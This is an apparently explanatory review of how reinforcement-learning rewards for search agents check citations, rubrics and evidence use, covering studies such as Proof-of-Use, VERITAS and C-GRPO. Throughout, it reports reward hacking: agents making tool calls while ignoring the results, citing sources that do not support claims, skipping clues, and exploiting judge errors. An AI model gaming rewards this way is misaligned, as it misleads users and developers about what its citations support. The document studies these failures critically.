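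The all-or-nothing scoring is crude. The claim about Veld's birth gets no credit for the correct town, and a page that supports half of a claim counts as irrelevant if another page supports all of it. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) can instead rate support as full, partial or absent. However, its instructions define full support as support for "most information" in the statement, so a wrong detail could pass. The reward is

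citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format score

With an F1 of 0.63 and perfect formatting, an answer earns 0.78. An answer with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing still earns 0.4.

### Rewards from entailment models

Before developers commonly used large language models for these checks, they used smaller entailment models, which classify whether one text implies another. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used an entailment model's outputs to reward Llama-2-7B. They first trained Llama on ChatGPT's answers to teach it to cite. Llama then received +0.2 for each sentence its sources supported and −0.2 for each other sentence. The same rewards and penalties applied to individual citations and to the facts that a good answer should contain.

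They assigned the reward for each sentence to its last token and the reward for each citation to its closing bracket. On ELI5, a combination of selection and reinforcement learning with these local rewards raised citation recall from 49.7 to 60.9 percent and precision from 45.7 to 60.2 percent. The same procedure with one total score per answer reached only 55.6 percent recall and 50.6 percent precision.

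Removing some of the rewards showed why a citation reward can't stand alone. These are the results of selection and fine-tuning on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions:

| Rewards | Expected facts included | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2% | 77.7% | 75.0% |
| Facts only | 41.3% | 49.5% | 67.5% |
| Citations only | 39.8% | 79.4% | 75.7% |

Removing the citation rewards hurt performance here much more than removing the reward for facts. But on questions that ask for a list, training with the citation rewards alone cut the recall of correct items from 17.5 to 12.6 percent. A reward that covers only citations does not penalize the model for leaving out an item.

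The same entailment model supplied the training rewards and the citation scores in the evaluation, so some of the gains may reflect its errors. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions, the share of sentences with support rose from 51.3 to 66.1 percent, but the share of claims that were factual barely changed, from 83.5 to 83.8 percent. The trained model also wrote 14 percent fewer sentences. Huang and colleagues inspected 30 responses and found that 63 percent of the citation errors were misreadings of a cited passage. Another 32 percent were redundant citations, including cases where the model apparently answered from memory and cited irrelevant passages.

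### Tool-call hacking

An agent can cite a page that supports its answer without having used the page. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes tool-call hacking, a form of reward hacking in which an agent makes well-formed tool calls and answers correctly, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. A developer can usually see whether the output of a calculator or code interpreter went into the answer. The influence of retrieved text is harder to see, so an agent can ignore it more easily.

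The researchers describe two signs of the problem. First, the agent settles on a narrow set of tools. They trained DeepResearcher+, a version of the existing agent DeepResearcher, with several search tools and a standard reward for formatting and correct answers. It made 94.6 percent of its tool calls to web search and only 3.2 percent to the browser that reads whole pages. Second, changing the retrieved text doesn't change the reasoning. When they replaced a tool's entire output with the single word "content", DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check.

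The second sign is much better evidence than the first, because an agent that mostly uses web search may still read the results carefully, and search snippets may be enough to answer many of the questions.

### How Proof-of-Use rewards evidence

Proof-of-Use makes the agent declare which evidence it is using. Every search result gets an identifier. After each tool call, before it continues reasoning, the agent must state whether the results were helpful (yes or no) and list the identifiers of any it intends to use. The reward has three parts.

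The citation check gives each of these declarations +1 or −1. To earn +1, the agent must use the required format, cite at least one result after a "yes" and none after a "no", and cite only identifiers that the tool returned. The attempt's score is the average over its steps, or 0 if the agent never calls a tool. An agent can pass this check by citing a result at random, or by answering "no" every time.

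The second part therefore tests whether the declaration depends on the evidence. The software records the probability q that the agent answers "yes", alters the search results, and measures the new probability q′. If the agent originally answered "yes", the software replaces the text the agent had cited with unrelated text, and the reward is q − q′. If the agent originally answered "no", the software replaces one result with a lure, a relevant-looking passage written by a language model, and the reward is q′ − q.

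| Original verdict | Altered evidence | q | q′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Cited page replaced by unrelated text | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| Yes | Cited page replaced by unrelated text | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| No | Lure inserted | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
| No | Lure inserted | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

To limit computation, the main experiments alter only one step per attempt, chosen at random from those that passed the citation check. The software recalculates a probability without continuing the attempt, so the altered text never enters the agent's research.

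Ma and colleagues specify that the lure is "not necessarily factual", which creates a problem. Suppose it contains the false claim that Tarnholm's railway arrived in 1901. An agent that accepts the passage as helpful earns a reward, while one that recognises the error and keeps its "no" earns nothing. This part of the reward therefore encourages confidence in text that may be false and gives the agent no incentive to check it. That could be harmful on the open web, where anyone can publish a relevant-looking page.

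The swap is also a narrow test of dependence, because it measures a change in the yes-or-no verdict, not in the later reasoning or the answer. Since the replacement text is off topic, an agent could earn the reward by recognising whether a result is about the right subject, then ignore the details and answer from memory.

The third part concerns the final answer. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores from 0 to 1 how well the cited evidence supports it. Another judge score measures whether it matches the reference answer. The reward combines the two:

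answer reward = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

α = σ(κ × (τ − c))

Here c is a running average of the policy's correctness, τ is the value of c at which the two scores have equal weight, and κ controls how sharply the weight shifts. With illustrative values of 0.5 for τ and 10 for κ, α is 0.95 when the policy gets 20 percent of answers right and 0.12 when it gets 70 percent right. A policy that rarely succeeds can therefore earn reward for supported answers, and correctness counts for more as the policy improves.

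The total reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the overall format is invalid, so correctness determines less than a third of it even late in training. With an α of 0.12, an attempt that scores +1 for its citations and +0.7 in the swap test gets a total of 0.90 if its answer is correct and well supported, or 0.61 if the answer is wrong but the cited page supports it. A correct answer from memory, without any tool calls, gets only 0.29. By contrast, the outcome gate in *ReCode* gave no credit for reasoning unless the program worked.

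### Proof-of-Use results

For Proof-of-Use, Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, starting with supervised training on trajectories from GPT-5. Across seven question sets, a judge rated an average of 67.4 percent of its answers correct, compared with 60.2 percent for DeepResearcher+ with the same tools. Its lead on F1 was smaller, 57.2 to 52.6. F1 is probably the fairer comparison because the model was also trained on a judge's correctness scores.

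Proof-of-Use had a similar lead on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that required a search tool absent from training. It scored 45.6, and DeepResearcher+ scored 37.1. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the original DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8, but lowered the Proof-of-Use score only to 43.9.

The GPT-5 trajectories alone can't explain these results, since the model averaged only 41.9 percent on the seven question sets after supervised training. They may still have helped, because DeepResearcher+ didn't start with the same supervised training.

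Ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, suggest the answer-support score matters most for stability. Without it, training was erratic and often collapsed late. With a fixed average of support and correctness, the model learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower score. Altering the evidence at two steps per attempt instead of one made training more stable and improved the final result.

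There is less evidence that the agent's reasoning came to depend on its sources. In the test that replaced a tool's output with the word "content", the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues report seeing this consistently, but they give only one example and no rate. The agent had also seen similar replacements in training. A more convincing test would change a relevant fact, such as the railway's date, and measure how often the final answer changed with it.

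### Beyond Correctness

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, take a cheaper approach by checking whether the parts of a trajectory agree with each other. The researchers, most of them at Amazon Web Services, use the word faithfulness for three kinds of agreement:

- Think–search: the query looks for something that the preceding reasoning identified as missing.
- Information–think: the reasoning after a search draws on what the search returned.
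- Think–answer: the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

Existing search agents usually wrote queries that were faithful to their reasoning, but their reasoning was often not faithful to the pages they retrieved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 93.5 percent of Search-R1's queries faithful to its reasoning on single-hop questions from Natural Questions. On multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, it judged only 56.4 percent of the reasoning faithful to the retrieved pages. A version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for correct formatting scored 23.6 percent on that measure, although its answers were just as accurate. It often wrote its next query without discussing the pages it had just retrieved.

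That example also shows a limit of the measure. An agent can use a page without writing about it, so low faithfulness may mean only that the agent wrote little. High faithfulness doesn't prove that the agent relied on the page either, since it could summarise the page accurately and still answer from memory.

Calling a large judge throughout training would have been slow and expensive, so Xu and colleagues trained a smaller one. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples of reasoning after a search, then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on most of them. The Qwen model agreed with Claude on 90 percent of the rest. In a separate set of 100 examples, it matched one researcher's labels on 91, compared with 85 for Claude.

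Their method, VERITAS, adds the new scores to Search-R1's exact-match reward:

reward = exact match + 0.05 × information–think + 0.02 × think–answer

The think–answer score depends on whether a string match finds the answer in the last piece of reasoning. The process scores have very little weight compared with Proof-of-Use, and accuracy fell when either weight went above 0.05. The policy trains on exact match alone for the first pass through the training data, and the other two rewards then phase in over half a pass.

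These are the averages over seven question sets:

| Training reward | Exact match | Information–think | Think–answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only (Search-R1) | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| With information–think | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| With think–answer | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| With both | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

The information–think reward accounts for nearly all of the benefit. It improved think–answer faithfulness as much as rewarding that faithfulness directly. The accuracy gain is small but probably not due to chance, since three training runs with this reward scored between 44.2 and 44.6.

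The gain in information–think faithfulness is less certain because the reward model used in training also measured the result. The 100 human labels can't confirm the gain, as they cover Search-R1's reasoning from before the policy trained against the reward model. The gain was also uneven, at 17 points on Natural Questions but only half a point on the multi-hop questions of 2WikiMultihopQA.

Starting the information–think reward at the beginning of training raised faithfulness further, to 76.6, but accuracy was 43.3 instead of 44.7. Xu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking and suggest that the early reward kept the policy from exploring other ways to reason. However, 43.3 is still slightly above the original Search-R1's accuracy, so the early reward may simply have improved the policy's use of its sources while limiting its gain in accuracy. An independent judge's ratings of both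 versions could help distinguish the two explanations.

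## How accurate citation judges are

A citation reward works only if the judge can tell supported claims from unsupported ones. To measure this, researchers split a report into pairs of one claim and one cited source. They fetch each source, have people label whether it is relevant to the claim and whether it supports the claim, and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. For example, a page that says Tarnholm's railway arrived in 1847 is relevant to the claim that the railway arrived in 1874, but doesn't support that claim.

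Problems with fetching sources or splitting them up can make good citations look bad. Naboulsi used a judge that searched the web to check whether cited works exist. When its searches became less reliable during data collection, it failed to confirm some real works, which inflated the measured rate of fabrication. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that showing the judge only the start of a source can multiply the apparent rate of unsupported citations. Splitting up the sources also causes errors when a claim rests on several of them. In the Tarnholm example, two pages together supported the claim that the railway reached Veld's birthplace in 1874, but both citations fail if the judge sees each page separately.

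### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues used this kind of pipeline to test 14 models. A parser extracted the links without a language model. One judge then compared each claim with up to 5,000 characters of the page to check relevance, and another checked the facts. The researchers calibrated the fact-checking judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

The frontier models' links nearly always worked, but the share of supported claims ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The three open-weight models produced a properly cited report on only 17 to 40 percent of questions.

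The researchers also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, relevant | GPT-5.4, supported | Claude Opus 4.6, relevant | Claude Opus 4.6, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

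The paper's headline drop of 42 percent is the average of two drops, of 62 and 22 percentage points. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models were overloaded with information. The drops could also have occurred because agents that search more write more claims that combine sources, and the pairwise check marks those claims as unsupported.

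A reward for working links and relevant pages misses this failure and could make it worse. Suppose one report has 20 citations, of which 16 support their claims and one is a dead link. Another has 20 working links to relevant pages, but only three support their claims. The first report scores 0.95 and the second scores 1, so GRPO would reinforce the second.

### Eight judges on one report

Several of the same researchers, at the accounting firm PwC, then tested the judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They built a single long report on 25 topics, including black holes and beekeeping. They then introduced 19 kinds of error into about 60 percent of its claims, including wrong dates, reversed causes, exaggerations and links to real pages on the wrong subject. One edited claim called the Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus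 textbook that defines it as infinite, so the source is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

The report yielded 624 pairs of claims and citations, each requiring one decision about relevance and one about support, for a total of 1,248. Six models labelled them first. A human reviewer then checked every label and settled the 378 cases where the models disagreed. In the final labels, 79.3 percent of the sources were relevant, but only 18.4 percent supported their claims.

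The table gives each judge's F1, the harmonic mean of its precision (the share of the citations it accepts that are good) and its recall (the share of good citations that it accepts). The last two columns are estimates for factual support, calculated from the published scores and pass rates. They may be off by a few citations.

| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance F1 | Support F1 | Bad citations accepted, of 509 | Good citations rejected, of 115 |
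|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 | 12 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 | 50 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 | 25 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 | 71 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 | 54 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 10 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 13 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 | 14 | 37 |

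More expensive judges were not reliably better. GPT-5-mini was the best at judging relevance and cost about a twenty-third as much as Claude Opus 4.6. Among Google's models, the small one matched the large one on relevance and scored higher on support. The ranking on support is uncertain because the confidence intervals all overlap. The judges may still differ on support, since the test has only 115 supported citations, too few to detect modest differences.

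The judges differ much more in the direction of their errors than in F1. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have similar scores for support, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted about six times as many bad citations, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected more than twice as many good ones. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is rejecting good citations. The rates support this on average, since the eight judges together rejected about 31 percent of the good citations and accepted about 6 percent of the bad ones. They were especially good at catching the planted errors, including about 86 percent of the subtlest kinds and nearly all negations. However, bad citations are so common in this report that three of the judges still accepted more than two bad citations for every good one they rejected.

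All eight judges were too strict about relevance, passing between 42.9 and 72.0 percent of sources. This may be partly because they were instructed to consider whether the page provides "supporting information", which mixes relevance with support.

Strict judges can also make agents look worse than they are. If a judge had GPT-5-mini's error rates for support, an agent whose citations were 79 percent sound would score 54 percent, about what Claude Opus 4.6 scored in the 14-model comparison. The real correction could be much smaller, because that comparison used ordinary reports instead of one full of planted errors.

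The benchmark is also limited because it was built from one synthetic report. Citations within a report share a style and often a source, so the 624 pairs carry less information than 624 independent cases would. GPT-5-mini, which scored highest on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest on support, both helped produce the first labels. On the 378 disputed decisions, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell behind GPT-5.4-mini on support, with an F1 of 0.672 against 0.780.

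### Disagreement over what counts as support

Human labels are not a perfect standard either. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's labels of full, partial or no support with those of human assessors on answers from 45 systems. The labels matched in 56 percent of cases when the assessors worked from scratch, and in 72 percent when they saw GPT-4o's label first. The two conditions covered different topics, but the gap suggests that people defer to labels they are shown. If so, the reviewer in the PwC benchmark may have deferred to the models too.

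GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessors in that study. Among the citations that people labelled from scratch, GPT-4o found no support for 18 percent, while the people found none for 35 percent. But when another person reassessed 537 pairs, their labels agreed more with GPT-4o's (kappa of 0.27) than with the original assessors' (0.07), though agreement was low in both cases.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found better agreement in a smaller test. Graduate students sorted 50 sentences from a research agent into six categories, such as hallucination and insufficient citations, with a kappa of 0.71 between annotators. The automatic method, which used GPT-5-mini, matched the final human label 76 percent of the time.

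Checking whether a claim is true is even harder than checking whether one page supports it. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists with PhD-level expertise checked claims from research reports in their own fields. They got 60.8 percent right on hidden test claims with known answers. Four fifths of those claims contained planted errors, so the specialists must have missed at least 24 percent of the false ones. Their accuracy rose to 90.9 percent over four rounds in which they reviewed evidence from models that disagreed with the existing labels.

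Much of the disagreement between automatic judges comes from where they draw the line. Goo and colleagues ran five of them on the same answers, and the share of citations they called unsupported ranged from about 3 to 18 percent. On human-labelled scientific claims, three of the judges were about equally good at ranking supported citations above unsupported ones, but their verdicts were very different:

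| Judge | Supported citations accepted | Unsupported citations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, a 3-billion-parameter citation model | 90% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 8% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 25% | 3% |

A developer can therefore make some judges stricter or more lenient by moving the threshold, without finding a better model. The choice is easy to get wrong if the labels are poor. In *AtomCite* (2026), a text-only judge of citations to document pages missed almost no errors, but only because it flagged nearly half of the supported claims as errors. Automatic labels made it look better than a judge that could see the page images, because the text-only judge's false alarms matched mistakes in the labels.

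### Two judges with 90 percent accuracy

The right threshold for a judge used in training depends on what the agent can learn from each kind of error the judge makes. Suppose an agent produces 100 citations, half of them good, and two judges each get 90 right. The lenient judge's 10 errors are all bad citations it accepted, and the strict judge's are all good citations it rejected.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
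|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a good citation | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average reward for a bad citation | 0.2 | 0 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the errors are random, the two judges teach the same lesson at this point. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a judge that makes random mistakes. The average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by

J / (standard deviation of the rewards), where J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

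The false-negative rate is the share of good outputs that the judge rejects. Both judges here have a J of 0.8. If each citation counts as one attempt in a large group, the gap is 1.63 for both, compared with 2.0 for a perfect judge. The agent learns more slowly, but still in the right direction. At a J of 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to produce bad outputs.

The judges stop being equivalent when the agent's share of bad citations changes. When 90 percent of citations are bad, the same formula gives a gap of 2.95 for the strict judge and 1.78 for the lenient one. When 90 percent are good, the figures are reversed. If the judges' errors are random, the strict judge therefore gives a clearer signal to a weak agent, and the lenient judge to a strong one.

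Real judges' mistakes follow patterns that an agent can learn. Suppose the lenient judge's 10 mistakes all involve pages that describe the right event but don't give the date in the claim. The agent can then put any year in a claim about Tarnholm's railway, cite the page on the railway, and still get full reward. If it uses only such citations, it gets full reward for claims that are all unsupported, and the judge's false-positive rate rises from 20 to 100 percent even though the judge hasn't changed.

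The strict judge's mistakes might all involve pages that support a claim indirectly, such as a page that dates the railway to four years after an 1870 fire when the claim gives the year as 1874. The agent would then learn to avoid these pages or leave out facts that need such an inference. Its reports would become narrower, but it would still earn reward only for good citations.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, found the same contrast in other tasks. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while false acceptances that a policy could trigger led to plateaus or collapse. There is less evidence on whether false acceptances do more harm than false rejections when both are random. In coding experiments with random errors and a J of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 without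 errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, caution that their coding experiments with unequal error rates don't establish a general preference for either type of error. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of verifier errors in agent tasks, so applying these results to citations is an extrapolation.

False rejections can do serious damage when the reward lets an agent avoid them by writing less. If a judge wrongly rejects 20 percent of good citations at random and the reward requires every claim to pass, a flawless report with ten claims passes only 11 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for one with three claims. Requiring support for every claim can shorten answers even without the added pressure from false rejections. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), response length dropped sharply within a few updates under such a reward.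 *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar shift toward brief or uninformative answers. Rewarding more detail in that study revealed a trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy.

This makes it hard to pick a judge from the PwC results. GPT-5.4-mini has a J of about 0.68 for support and GPT-OSS-120B about 0.51, so GPT-5.4-mini would be the better training signal if errors were random. But it accepts about 14 percent of bad citations, compared with 2 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, which gives an agent more mistakes to exploit. Leung and colleagues' advice to concentrate on excessive strictness could therefore backfire if a developer just lowers the threshold. Because agreement on a benchmark poorly predicts training results, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start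 and end of training.

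## Rubrics for long searches and research reports

A report can support every claim with a good citation and still leave out much of what the reader asked for. To reward coverage as well as support, developers use a rubric, a list of separate criteria on which a judge scores an output. Rubrics also let developers train models on tasks with no single right answer, such as surveying a research field.

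### The weighted score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about medicine and science. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 items on average. Each item had a label that set its weight: 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased the pitfalls so that avoiding the error earned the credit. GPT-4o-mini marked each item 1 or 0, and the software combined the marks:

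reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. Suppose one answer calculates the 780 and recommends giving all of it, while another consists only of "about 150 milliequivalents".

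| Rubric item | Weight | Full dose | Bare "about 150" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
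| Reward | | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The risky answer scores higher because it also earns credit for using the patient's data. A weighted sum always allows points from other items to offset a failure on the critical item, unless the critical item outweighs all the others combined.

In a second version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This judge can treat a dangerous dose as disqualifying, but a developer can't see how it weighed the items. The single rating gave the best results overall. These are the scores on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians:

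| What the training judge saw besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Rubrics helped, but so did the information in the reference answers. A reference answer alone accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the first row and the best one, and rubrics written without it did hardly better. The weights seem to matter little. In a separate comparison, the full rubrics scored 37.2, rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8, and rubrics with only the essential items scored 34.9. Using one generic list for every question also worked less well, because it misses what a particular question requires.

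### Turning a search question into a rubric

A multi-hop search question already contains its own rubric, because the agent should be able to confirm every clue in it. Zhang and colleagues built on this in *Chaining the Evidence* with Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, or CaRR. Before training, a language model splits each question into statements that contain a single fact, with placeholders for the entities the agent has to find. The Tarnholm question might become:

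1. E1 designed the Orlen lighthouse.
2. E1 designed the concert hall in Vask.
3. E1 was born in E2.
4. The railway reached E2 in E0.

The placeholder E0 stands for the answer. After each attempt, a judge searches the final response for the name of every placeholder entity. A statement fails if the response doesn't name all of its entities. The software then collects what the agent read on the pages it cites, and the judge decides whether this text fully supports each remaining statement with the names filled in. Finally, the software links the supported statements that share an entity and keeps only those that connect to the answer. The rubric reward is the share of all statements that pass all three checks.

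The last check is the least obvious. Suppose two attempts both name Veld, Tarnholm and 1874, and both cite pages on the railway. The first also cites pages on Veld's birth but none on the buildings, while the second cites pages on both buildings but none on Veld's birth.

| Statement | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Veld designed the Orlen lighthouse | Unsupported | Supported but unconnected |
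| Veld designed the concert hall in Vask | Unsupported | Supported but unconnected |
| Veld was born in Tarnholm | Connected | Unsupported |
| The railway reached Tarnholm in 1874 | Connected | Connected |
| Rubric reward | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The second attempt supports more statements, but none of its cited sources link the architect to the town, so its evidence about the buildings does not help establish the answer.

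CaRR pools the text of all the cited pages, so a statement that needs evidence from two pages can pass, unlike in the claim-by-claim tests of citation judges. The agent also doesn't have to attach the right page to the right sentence. To stop agents from citing everything they find, the software reads at most 20 cited URLs.

### Adding the rubric to the outcome reward

Zhang and colleagues combine the rubric reward with a check of the final answer in a method called C-GRPO:

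reward = 0.7 × outcome + 0.3 × outcome × (rubric reward / highest rubric reward in the group)

If the first attempt has a rubric reward of 0.5 and the best in its group has 0.75, the ratio is 0.67. The attempt's total reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.67, or 0.9. A wrong answer gets 0 however well the agent documented it. *ReCode* used the same kind of gate for programs. The gate is stricter than Proof-of-Use, which can reward a well-supported wrong answer. As in *ReCode*, the extra score also lets GRPO learn from groups in which every attempt is correct. Combining outcome and rubric rewards is common. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, concludes that rubric rewards complement checkable rewards.

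### Shortcuts under outcome-only training

The researchers trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 synthetic questions, after a first stage of imitating trajectories from a stronger model. They tested the agents on four sets of hard search questions. Each agent could use either 64,000 tokens of context, the limit during reinforcement learning, or 128,000. These are the 30-billion-parameter model's average scores:

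| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| C-GRPO | 38.2 | 43.0 |

Outcome-only training helped when the agent had a tight length limit but did nothing when the limit was looser. The number of tool calls during training may explain this. Under both rewards, it first fell as the agents learned to stay within the length limit. It then kept rising under C-GRPO, but under the outcome reward it rose slightly and fell again. Zhang and colleagues attribute this second fall to agents working out the answer from the last few clues and skipping the rest. The outcome reward doesn't discourage this because such answers are often right.

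One training question gives clues about hospitals, a former capital and a bus station that lead to a scenic road in Ontario, and asks which body took over the road in the early 1970s. The outcome-trained agent identified the road and answered correctly after 21 rounds, but it never identified the city, which its notes list as possibly Ottawa or St. Paul. The C-GRPO agent took 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston, and cited a source for each clue.

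On a test question, the same habit led to a wrong answer. The question describes two married spies and asks for the nationality of a journalist whom one of them helped. After 37 rounds, the outcome-trained agent gave up on identifying the spies, picked a well-known American author of spy novels, and answered "American". The C-GRPO agent identified the couple and correctly answered "Australian" after 54 rounds. However, in its reasoning it noticed that a source didn't match a detail in the question and continued, "but we can cite that". A reward for documented clues may also encourage an agent to cite sources that don't fully support its claims.

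BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are very hard to find. On a set of these questions that all the agents could solve, the C-GRPO agent satisfied and connected an average of 5.2 of 10.1 statements, compared with 4.0 for the outcome-trained agent and 4.5 before reinforcement learning. C-GRPO trains directly for this measure, so an improvement is unsurprising, but its agent still left about half of the statements without connected evidence when it answered correctly.

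The judge appears to be accurate on statements this simple. In a manual check of ten trajectories, it made three errors on 128 hidden entities (97.7 percent accuracy) and eight on 164 statements (95.1 percent). All ten trajectories came from the model before reinforcement learning, so the check doesn't test whether the judge stayed accurate once the policy had trained against it. It also doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

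### Credit for wrong attempts

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using the smaller model and the longer context:

| Version | BrowseComp | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.1 | 30.3 |
| Outcome reward only | 14.7 | 28.7 |
| Full C-GRPO | 17.5 | 36.6 |
| Without the check for names | 16.5 | 34.3 |
| Without the check for connection | 15.1 | 31.9 |
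| Rubric reward for wrong attempts too | 13.3 | 27.1 |

Without the check for connection, agents learned to find entities that fit individual statements but were unrelated to the answer. Changing the rubric's weight from 0.3 also lowered the average, from 36.6 to 32.4 at a weight of 0.5 and to 30.8 at 0.1. Such large swings suggest that chance played some part in these results too.

The largest loss came from giving wrong attempts credit for their rubric scores, which left the agent worse than before reinforcement learning. This happened because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards when it computes advantages, so small rewards can produce advantages as large as those from full rewards. In a group of eight, six attempts might run over the length limit and get 0, while the other two give wrong answers but earn 0.3 each because they have the highest rubric reward in the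 group. Each of those two gets an advantage of +1.62, the same as each of the two correct attempts in a group of eight in the first Tarnholm example. Zhang and colleagues report that groups with few correct attempts or many over-long ones are common early in training.

Other researchers reward wrong attempts on purpose. In the example where an agent does everything right but misreads 1874 as 1847, an outcome reward treats the attempt as a complete failure. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, wanted to use such near misses. Their method, E-GRPO, takes advantage of the way developers produce synthetic questions, by chaining known entities together and then hiding their names. The software keeps the list of names and counts how many appear word for word in the agent's reasoning. A correct attempt earns 1, and a wrong one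 earns

reward = 0.3 × (share of entities named / highest share in the group)

If the hidden entities are Veld and Tarnholm, the agent that misreads the year earns 0.3, and one that never finds the architect earns 0. No judge is involved in this score, so the policy can't raise it with persuasive writing. The policy could still raise it by listing many candidate names in its reasoning, because a mention counts whether or not the agent has found evidence for that name.

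Naming more of the entities is correlated with success. Zhao and colleagues had an agent attempt each question eight times. On 1,939 questions, the correct attempts named more of the entities than the failed ones, and on 487 they named fewer. Training with the extra credit raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on seven question-answering sets from 61.4 to 64.2. The same model's BrowseComp score rose from 6.3 to 9.3, while a 30-billion-parameter model's rose only from 12.3 to 12.9.

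Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they ran E-GRPO on their own data. With the shorter context, the larger model scored 13.1 on BrowseComp, below the 16.0 it scored with the outcome reward alone, but E-GRPO did slightly better on two of the other test sets. The two groups used different questions and models, so neither result refutes the other.

Partial credit probably works only if it measures progress toward the right answer. E-GRPO compares the entities the agent finds with the true ones. CaRR's judge doesn't make this comparison, so on a question about an architect, for example, the agent could pursue the wrong one, find pages that fit several vague clues, and build a supported chain to a wrong answer. Requiring a correct final answer for partial credit removes most of this risk, but the credit then can't help the policy learn from questions it always fails.

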